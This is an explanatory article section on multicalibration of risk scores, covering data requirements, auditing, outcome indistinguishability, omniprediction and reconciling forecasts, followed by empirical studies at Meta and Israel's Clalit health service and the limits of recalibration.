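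Until June 2026, every method that achieved this rate produced randomized scores, so two people with identical records could get different scores. The best method for producing fixed scores needed about $1/\varepsilon^6$ records. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) proved that fixed scores can also achieve the $1/\varepsilon^3$ rate.

A developer can't always get calibrated fixed scores by drawing each person's random score once and keeping it. Noarov and Roth imagine two equally common kinds of people, those who always default and those who always repay. A model gives each defaulter a score of one-third with probability two-thirds, and a score of two-thirds otherwise. For repayers it does the reverse. Among people with a score of one-third, exactly a third repay, so the random scores are calibrated. But if the developer chooses one of the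 two scores for each kind of person and keeps it, the scores will be off by at least 17 percentage points on average.

Their solution depends on how often a kind of person appears in the data. If the kind is common, the developer can estimate its repayment rate and allow only scores close to that rate. If it is rare, the developer can allow a wide range of scores, because the errors from fixing the random choices for many rare kinds mostly cancel out.

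Randomness does save data under *calibrated multiaccuracy*, which combines multiaccuracy with calibration for the whole population. (The lender's original scores satisfied it.) Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, worked out the rates for random and fixed scores. The table shows how much more data each standard takes when a developer wants to halve the error, ignoring logarithmic factors:

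| Standard | Records needed | Halving the error multiplies the data by |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration for the whole population | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random scores | $1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$ | 5.7 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | $1/\varepsilon^{8/3}$ | 6.3 |
| Multicalibration, random or fixed scores | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | 8 |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | $1/\varepsilon^7$ | 128 |

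Predicting several linked quantities takes still more data. For example, a hospital might want calibrated predictions of both the average length of a patient's stay and its variance. Predicting $k$ such quantities takes about $1/\varepsilon^{k+2}$ samples, according to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026).

The methods that need the least data go through the subgroups one by one, which is impossible if the collection contains, for example, every subgroup that a small decision tree can define. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives a method that uses a learning algorithm to search the collection instead. It needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ records, where $d$ is the collection's VC dimension, while earlier methods of this kind needed $1/\varepsilon^7$ or more.

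### Checking someone else's scores

An auditor who receives a finished model may face a harder computing task than the developer did. Okoroafor proves that for some collections, an efficient method can train a multicalibrated model, but no efficient method can closely estimate the multicalibration error of a model that someone else supplies. (The proof relies on a standard assumption in complexity theory.)

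The difficulty comes from adding up a subgroup's errors across score levels. The scores may be too high at one level and too low at another, and each search can cover only one pattern of these errors. Ten score levels give 1,024 patterns, and 50 give more than a quadrillion.

An auditor can avoid this by testing for *swap multicalibration*, a stricter standard. The auditor finds the worst subgroup separately at each score level, then adds up the errors. This takes only two searches per level, or 20 for ten levels. A model that passes also satisfies ordinary multicalibration with the same tolerance. A model that fails might still satisfy the ordinary standard, but the search gives the auditor specific subgroups and scores to examine. The stricter test may need more data, because the amount required grows with the number of score levels times $d$.

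### Predicting one case at a time

Some systems have to learn while making predictions. A hospital might score patients as they arrive and learn each patient's outcome before scoring the next, while the mix of patients changes unpredictably. Researchers then measure the total error over $T$ predictions. For each score value, they take the difference between the number of outcomes the scores implied and the number that occurred, then add up these differences.

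Even a forecaster who knows every patient's true risk would accumulate some error. Suppose they make a million predictions and round them to 100 different scores. Rounding adds an error of up to 0.01 per prediction, or 10,000 in total. Each score applies to about 10,000 patients, and the number of outcomes among them will typically differ from its expected value by up to 50, which adds up to about 5,000 more over the 100 scores. Using more scores would reduce the rounding error but increase the error from chance variation. With the best number of scores, the total error over $T$ predictions is roughly $T^{2/3}$.

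*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no method can do better than this for multicalibration, apart from logarithmic factors. Plain calibration is slightly easier because a forecaster can deliberately misstate some chances so that the errors cancel out. The proof rules out this strategy by using three subgroups, in which the score is well above the true chance, well below it, or about right, so that overestimates can't cancel out underestimates.

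Those subgroups depend on the scores themselves. If the subgroups instead depend only on facts about the patients, and their number is fixed, multicalibration is no harder than plain calibration as $T$ grows, because the hospital can run a separate forecaster for each combination of subgroups. The paper shows that multicalibration is again harder than plain calibration when the number of subgroups grows slowly with $T$.

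### What a score means for one person

A borrower with a score of 60% will either repay or default, so nobody can observe whether the true chance was 60%. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, suggest judging scores by whether they could have generated the outcomes we see. For each person, imagine tossing a coin weighted by the score to produce a simulated outcome, $\tilde{Y}$. The scores satisfy *outcome indistinguishability* if, for every test $t$ in a chosen class,

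$$\bigl|P(t(x, Y) = 1) - P(t(x, \tilde{Y}) = 1)\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is a randomly chosen person's record and $Y$ is the real outcome. In their illustration, a medical board examines a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either real or simulated outcomes and tries to tell which kind it has.

The board can detect more if it sees the scores. In the lending example before any corrections, 220 of the 400 first-time borrowers repaid. The simulation also produces 220 repayments on average, 60 from people with a score of 30% and 160 from people with a score of 80%. A test that uses only who the borrowers are and whether they repaid therefore can't distinguish the simulation from reality by the first-time borrowers' total. A test that also uses the scores can count repayments by first-time borrowers with a score of 30%, which number 120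 in reality and about 60 in the simulation. Dwork and colleagues prove that passing every test of the first kind is essentially the same as multiaccuracy, and that passing every test of the second kind is essentially the same as multicalibration.

They also consider boards that can request the score of any real or hypothetical patient, and boards that can read the program's code. Satisfying these boards can require a vastly larger model, even if each test runs quickly. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a risk score, because querying allows much stronger tests than a list of past predictions does, with the same computing power.

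A borrower's score can be wrong even if the scores pass these tests, because passing means only that nobody using the tests could show from the outcomes that the scores are wrong. Suppose half of all applicants are certain to repay and the other half are certain to default, but no feasible computation on the lender's data can tell them apart. A score of 50% for everyone would pass, although it is wrong for every applicant. Multicalibration also answers only part of the reference-class objection. People with a given score repay at nearly the same rate in every subgroup in the collection, but they may repay at a different rate in a subgroup outside it.

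New information can reveal errors in such a model. If the lender starts collecting rent payment records, a test that uses them may distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones. The lender can then resume the correction algorithm from its existing scores. Dwork and colleagues show that the number of substantial corrections is limited, because each one brings the scores closer to people's true chances.

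### One set of scores for different decisions

People who use the same scores may want different things from them. Suppose two lenders gain 1 from each borrower who repays. The first loses 1 from each default, so it should lend when the chance of repayment is above 50%. The second loses only a third as much, so its threshold is 25%. The table shows how correcting the scores of the 1,000 applicants at 30% affects each lender:

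| | Approved before | Gain before | Approved after | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender (50% threshold) | Nobody | 0 | 200 first-time borrowers | 40 |
| Second lender (25% threshold) | All 1,000 | 66.7 | 200 first-time borrowers | 93.3 |

The same correction helps both lenders, and neither has to train a new model. *Omniprediction* generalises this idea. An omnipredictor is a single set of scores that many decision-makers can convert into decisions with simple rules, such as thresholds. Each does nearly as well as they would with the best model from some benchmark class, even one trained for their particular gains and losses.

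Noarov and Roth explain that multicalibration for a suitable collection of subgroups guarantees omniprediction. Omniprediction doesn't guarantee multicalibration, and it is easier to achieve. For many kinds of gains and losses, the data it requires grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$. A vendor could therefore sell scores that serve every lender well without being calibrated for every subgroup. The lending example also shows that decision-makers' gains don't measure what happens to applicants. The second lender earns more after the correction by refusing 800 people it would have approved, including 180 who would have repaid.

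### When two accurate models disagree

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person very different scores. An applicant rejected by one model could reasonably ask why the lender didn't use the other. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that this disagreement can be used to improve the models.

Their method looks for a large set of people to whom one model gives much higher scores than the other. Suppose model A gives 1,000 applicants a 70% chance of repaying and model B gives them 40%. The models can't both be right about how many will repay, and past records can be used to check them. If 450 of 1,000 past applicants with these scores repaid, model A's scores were 25 percentage points too high. Lowering them to 45% reduces model A's total squared error by 62.5 and leaves the models five points apart. For other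 applicants, model B may need correcting instead.

The two sides repeat this until the models nearly agree about almost everyone. Like the multicalibration algorithm, the process has to end because each correction reduces the squared error of at least one model. Reaching agreement on all but 1% of people takes little more data than measuring the average outcome in one subgroup that makes up 1% of the population.

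Earlier research often found equally accurate models that disagreed. Roth and colleagues attribute this to the limits developers place on a model's form. For example, two decision trees of a fixed depth may both be the best available, yet disagree. A corrected model doesn't have to be a tree of that depth, so it can improve on both.

This gives people a way to contest a score. A consumer group that thinks a lender's model is wrong can offer its own, and if the two differ substantially, repayment records will show that at least one needs correcting. But both sides must accept the same data, and if the records misstate who repaid, the models may converge on the same mistake.

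Even with good data, Roth and colleagues guarantee only that two forecasters will agree, not that their forecasts will be true. They compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. No record of past weather could distinguish the two, although the true chance of rain tomorrow is 50% in the first and either zero or 100% in the second. Two forecasters who both say 50% have no disagreement to resolve, even if they live in the second world, where both are wrong.

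The models will also still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is in this last 1% and gets no comfort from the models' agreement about everyone else. They suggest that, because there are so few such people, a decision-maker can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever score is more favourable. An auditor should check who these people are, because the guarantee covers the population as a whole and would still hold if most of the 1% came from one subgroup.

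## Judging whether corrected scores protect people in practice

Multicalibration may achieve little where ordinary training has already produced scores that are well calibrated for many subgroups. Researchers have tested it on public datasets, in Meta's products and on the records of an Israeli health service. The benefit has depended mainly on dataset size and the quality of the original model.

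### When ordinary training is enough

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular datasets, such as mortgage and income records, and four datasets of images or text. For each dataset they chose 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups, such as Black women or married people over 60, each with at least 0.5% of the data. They then found the subgroup with the largest *calibration error*, the average gap between scores and outcomes.

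They also tried older recalibration methods, including *Platt scaling* and *isotonic regression*. Each fits a single curve that converts old scores into new ones, so two people with the same old score always get the same new score. These methods can't correct an error that affects only one subgroup, but they take seconds to run and need no tuning.

The table shows the worst subgroup's calibration error, in percentage points, for six kinds of model that predict Americans' use of medical care:

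| Model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| Random forest | 8.3 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| Logistic regression | 8.3 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Decision tree | 16.6 | 18.6 | 10.4 |
| Support vector machine | 18.6 | 21.8 | 10.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

The algorithm didn't help the three models that were already well calibrated, but it greatly improved the other three. Its results, including its 83.5% accuracy, are the same for all six models, probably because the best settings used all the training data for the correction and left nothing of the original models. Predicting the more common outcome for everyone would give about 83% accuracy on this dataset.

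Multicalibration reduced the worst subgroup's error on the mortgage data by three to seven points for the better models. But the correction needs records that the model hasn't trained on, because a neural network may fit its training data so closely that no errors remain to correct. The neural network had the lowest worst-subgroup error when the researchers set aside 40% of the training data for the correction. Its accuracy was highest when they set aside 10%, about two percentage points above its accuracy at 40%.

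The algorithm was more useful for large models trained on images and text, where it reduced the worst subgroup's error in five of six cases. For a model that detects cancer in lymph node images, the error fell from 7 points to 2. For one that detects abusive comments, it fell from 6 points to 4.3, though isotonic regression reduced it to 3.2. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying the older methods first, because the multicalibration algorithms were so sensitive to their settings that finding good settings could take hours.

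### Correcting scores without a list of subgroups

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers at Meta often couldn't say which subgroups they should protect. The paper's method, MCGrad, needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and searches for the subgroups itself.

MCGrad trains a series of small decision trees to correct the original model's errors and gives them the model's score as an extra feature. In the lending example from the previous section, a tree could split applicants by whether their score is below 50% and then by whether they have borrowed before, which would isolate the 200 first-time borrowers whose scores were too low. As with the original algorithm, one correction can make another necessary, so MCGrad trains new trees using the corrected scores, sometimes for more than 20 rounds.

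After each round, MCGrad checks the average *log loss* on records set aside for testing. A score's log loss is higher the lower the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If someone repays, a score that predicted an 80% chance of repayment has a log loss of 0.22, while one that predicted 20% has a log loss of 1.61. MCGrad stops when the average no longer falls, and if the first round doesn't lower it, MCGrad keeps the original scores.

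Tax and colleagues used it to correct logistic regression models on 11 public datasets. They measured the worst subgroup's error relative to the error expected by chance. They did this for a short list of chosen subgroups and for a large set that a computer generated from the features.

| Method | Average reduction, generated subgroups | Average reduction, chosen subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
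| Earlier tree-based method | 12% | 51% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

MCGrad protected the chosen subgroups slightly better than the earlier tree-based method did, even though only the earlier method was given a list of them. With 1,000 subgroups, MCGrad added about 20 microseconds to each prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the original algorithm.

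Meta now uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. On one internal platform, the company ran live A/B tests that replaced Platt scaling with MCGrad in 27 models. The change significantly improved 24 of them, and Meta adopted the new versions. On another platform, MCGrad reduced log loss for 88.7% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 1.4%. In a later round of 65 models it helped 80.3%, but a tenth of the models got worse by at least 1.75%. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and mostly blamed engineers' mistakes, such as testing a model on a different population from the one it was trained on.

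### Better predictions and less discrimination

There is less conflict than Tax and colleagues suggest between their results and the earlier finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. On the two smallest datasets, which Hansen and colleagues had also used, MCGrad reduced the error by only 3% and 4%. The largest reduction, 93%, was on a dataset of 3.2 million people, about 16 times the size of the largest tabular dataset in the earlier study. Both studies also found that the original algorithm often did little for models that were already reasonably good.

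The starting model probably matters too. Logistic regression misses many patterns that decision trees can learn, so some of MCGrad's improvement on public data may come from adding a more flexible model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 27 models in the A/B tests already consisted of decision trees. A developer with a few thousand records and a well-calibrated model can therefore expect little from the correction, while one with millions of records has good reason to try it.

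The production results are weak evidence about discrimination because they don't include calibration by subgroup. Suppose a model's average log loss is 0.50 for everybody, and a correction lowers it to 0.48 for 95% of people but raises it to 0.70 for the other 5%. The overall average falls to 0.491, an improvement of 1.8%, which is better than the median result at Meta. MCGrad looks for subgroups with inaccurate scores, so it is less likely than most methods to have this effect, but its stopping rule uses only the overall average. An auditor should ask for each subgroup's log loss and calibration error before and after the correction.

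### Heart disease, fractures and COVID-19

The best evidence by subgroup comes from Clalit Health Services, which insures more than half of Israel's population. *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) tested two widely used scores, the Pooled Cohort Equations for heart disease and FRAX for bone fractures, each on more than a million patients. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for many combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

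The researchers corrected the scores with an adapted version of the multicalibration algorithm, then compared each subgroup's average predicted risk with how often the outcome occurred. The variance of this measure across subgroups fell by 98.8% for heart disease and 94.3% for fractures. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, fell by about 89% and 76%.

These are large improvements, and the researchers measured them on patients whose records the algorithm hadn't used. But *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, notes that those patients also came from Clalit and that every subgroup had at least 5,000 people. Individual scores can also be wrong even when a subgroup's average is right, as happened with the first-time borrowers.

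Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, addressed part of the first concern. They corrected scores in one population and tested them in another that differed in place and time or in its share of migrants. The correction still reduced the average subgroup error by 72%.

Clalit used a similar correction at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it had no patient data for predicting deaths. Barda, Riesel and colleagues (*Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, 2020) first trained a model to predict severe respiratory infection or sepsis, using the records of about a million members. They then adjusted its scores to match China's published death rates by age and sex, allowing each subgroup's average to differ from its target by up to one percentage point.

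Clalit began using the score in March 2020, just before Israel's first COVID-19 death. Staff phoned members with a risk of at least 10%, and doctors reconsidered hospital admission for infected patients in that group. Later, the researchers checked the score on 4,179 patients, 143 of whom had died. A threshold of 5% flagged 15% of patients, including 88% of those who died. The American Centers for Disease Control's list of risk factors flagged 40% of patients, including 98% of those who died. The correction also made the scores much better calibrated overall.

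The study gives little evidence about fairness to younger patients. Only five of the 3,091 patients under 60 died. Even if the scores had predicted ten deaths and that prediction was accurate, five or fewer would have occurred by chance about 7% of the time. The permitted error of one percentage point was also about six times this group's death rate of 0.16%. Like the other Clalit studies, this one tested the scores without measuring whether using them improved anyone's health.

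### Measuring the worst subgroup

If an auditor searches hundreds of subgroups and reports the largest error, the result will usually come from a tiny subgroup with unusual luck. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose adjusting for this. For a subgroup $g$ of $n_g$ people, they find the range of scores where predictions and outcomes differ most in total:

$$D_g = \max_{\text{score ranges}} \frac{|\text{number of outcomes} - \text{sum of scores}|}{n_g}$$

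They then calculate the noise to expect if the scores were perfectly calibrated, and weight the error accordingly:

$$\sigma_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} S_i(1-S_i)} \qquad \text{weighted error} = D_g \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{all}}}{\sigma_g}$$

where $S_i$ is a person's score and $\sigma_{\text{all}}$ is the noise for the whole population.

One experiment recalibrated a model that predicts which California households own a tablet computer, using up to 1,000 generated subgroups with as few as ten households each. After isotonic regression, the largest weighted error fell from 5.7 to 1.7 percentage points, but the largest unweighted error rose from 41 to 53 points. That rise may not mean that recalibration badly harmed anyone, because chance alone would typically produce an error of about 20 points in subgroups that small, and the worst of 1,000 would be higher still.

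The weighting can also hide serious errors. If a subgroup's scores resemble everyone else's, its weight is the square root of its share of the population. A 30-point error in a subgroup with a 1% share therefore counts as three points. As with approval rates, an auditor with plenty of data should also report the unweighted error, along with its ratio to the noise and the number of people affected.

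To judge whether the worst subgroup's result could be due to chance, the auditor can simulate outcomes from the scores many times and find the worst subgroup each time. If the real result is no worse than most of the simulated ones, it isn't good evidence of a problem.

Small subgroups also suffer when a developer sets records aside for the correction, because the original model then trains on even fewer of their members. Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, studied this problem by predicting income and employment in ten American states over four years, testing up to 81 subgroups at once, most of them with less than 0.25% of the population. Training on blends of randomly paired records, a technique called *Mixup*, improved both accuracy and calibration, and adding a multicalibration correction improved calibration further. Fair Mixup, a version that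 balances the groups and penalises unfairness during training, made both accuracy and calibration worse in nearly every experiment.

### Missing attributes and missing labels

An auditor who doesn't know people's race or sex can guess them from other data. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, show that even imperfect guesses put a limit on the true error. If the guesses are wrong about subgroup membership for a share $e$ of the population, and the model's average squared error is $L$, then

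$$\text{true error} \le \text{error measured with the guesses} + \min\bigl(e, \sqrt{L \times e}\bigr)$$

Both errors are a subgroup's average calibration gap multiplied by its share of the population.

With California income data that didn't include race, correcting a decision tree for the guessed subgroups lowered this limit from 0.21 to 0.13. For a decision tree that reads chest X-rays, with neither race nor sex recorded, it fell from 0.42 to 0.13. Two better X-ray models already had limits of 0.11 and 0.12, and correcting them made almost no difference.

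Like other measures weighted by a subgroup's share of the population, this limit is much looser for small subgroups. A limit of 0.06 keeps the average gap within 12 percentage points for a subgroup that makes up half the population, but within only 120 points for one that makes up 5%. The limit therefore has no effect on the smaller subgroup, since the gap can't exceed 100 points.

A low error rate can also be misleading. In the income data, the guesses about who was a Black woman were wrong for only 2.7% of people. But if Black women made up 2.7% of the population, an auditor could get the same error rate by guessing that nobody was one. The auditor should check how many members of the subgroup the guesses correctly identify. Better still, the auditor could ask a random sample of people for their race and sex, with their consent, and measure calibration directly.

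Some labels may also be missing. A hospital might have a list of confirmed cases of a disease but no reliable list of people without it. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to measure calibration using confirmed cases, an unlabelled sample of the population and the overall base rate.

Suppose 10% of the population has the disease, and 5% of confirmed cases are older women with a score of 20%. Older women who have both this score and the disease should then make up 0.5% of the population. If the unlabelled sample shows that 4% of the population are older women with this score, then 12.5% of them have the disease (0.5 ÷ 4), and the score is too high.

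In Futami and Ishida's experiments, such estimates could come close to those from complete labels, and correcting scores with incomplete labels could improve calibration. But this calculation assumes that confirmed cases are a random sample of all cases. If doctors miss the disease more often in older women, the list of confirmed cases will include too few of them, and their scores will wrongly appear too high.

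### Problems that remain after the correction

Recalibration moves scores toward the recorded outcome, so it can be harmful when the label is biased. Suppose 40% of people in each of two equally large groups are ill, but doctors diagnose 80% of the cases in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded illness rates are therefore 32% and 20%. A model that can't distinguish the groups might give everyone a score of 26%. Correcting it by group raises the first group's scores to 32% and lowers the second's to 20%, so a hospital that offers help to people with scores above 25% will stop helping the second group. Multicalibrating the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness would also have fitted its scores to a biased label.

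*Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) objects to adjusting scores without asking why they are wrong. Its example is the Framingham heart-disease score, which overestimated risk for Japanese American men and underestimated it for Indigenous Australians. Researchers recalibrated the score for both groups without discussing the cause in either. The best remedy for a biased label is to measure the real outcome in a sample of each group, for example with blood tests that don't depend on past diagnoses, and correct the scores to match. A developer can train a model on one outcome and correct it using another, as Clalit did with its COVID-19 score, but only for subgroups whose true rates someone has measured.

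Scores are harder to correct when information is missing. In Clalit's COVID-19 study, 84% of patients had no earlier test for C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation. Suppose 1,000 untested people look identical in their records, but 950 have a 1% risk of dying and 50 have a 21% risk. Their average risk is 2%, so a well-calibrated model can give them all a score of 2%, which is below Clalit's 5% threshold. No correction based on these records can separate the 50 high-risk people from the rest. The health service could test a random sample of untested members to learn how much their risks vary, then decide whether to test the rest.

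A correction may also leave out the subgroup that needs it. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* reports that heart-risk scores, including the Pooled Cohort Equations, were less well calibrated for people with certain conditions, such as heart failure. Clalit's correction of the Pooled Cohort Equations used age and social characteristics but not medical conditions. The corrected scores could be right on average for women in their sixties but wrong for those with heart failure. Developers can reduce this risk by using a method like MCGrad to search all the medical features, and by adding subgroups that doctors or patients report.

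People can use an accurate score unfairly. Clalit used its COVID-19 score to warn people at high risk and monitor them more closely. An overcrowded hospital could use the same score to refuse beds to the patients most likely to die, and an insurer could use it to refuse them cover. The score would be equally well calibrated in all three cases, but its use would help older and chronically ill people in the first and harm them in the other two. An auditor therefore needs to know what happens to people above and below each threshold, and whether the threshold is the same for every subgroup.
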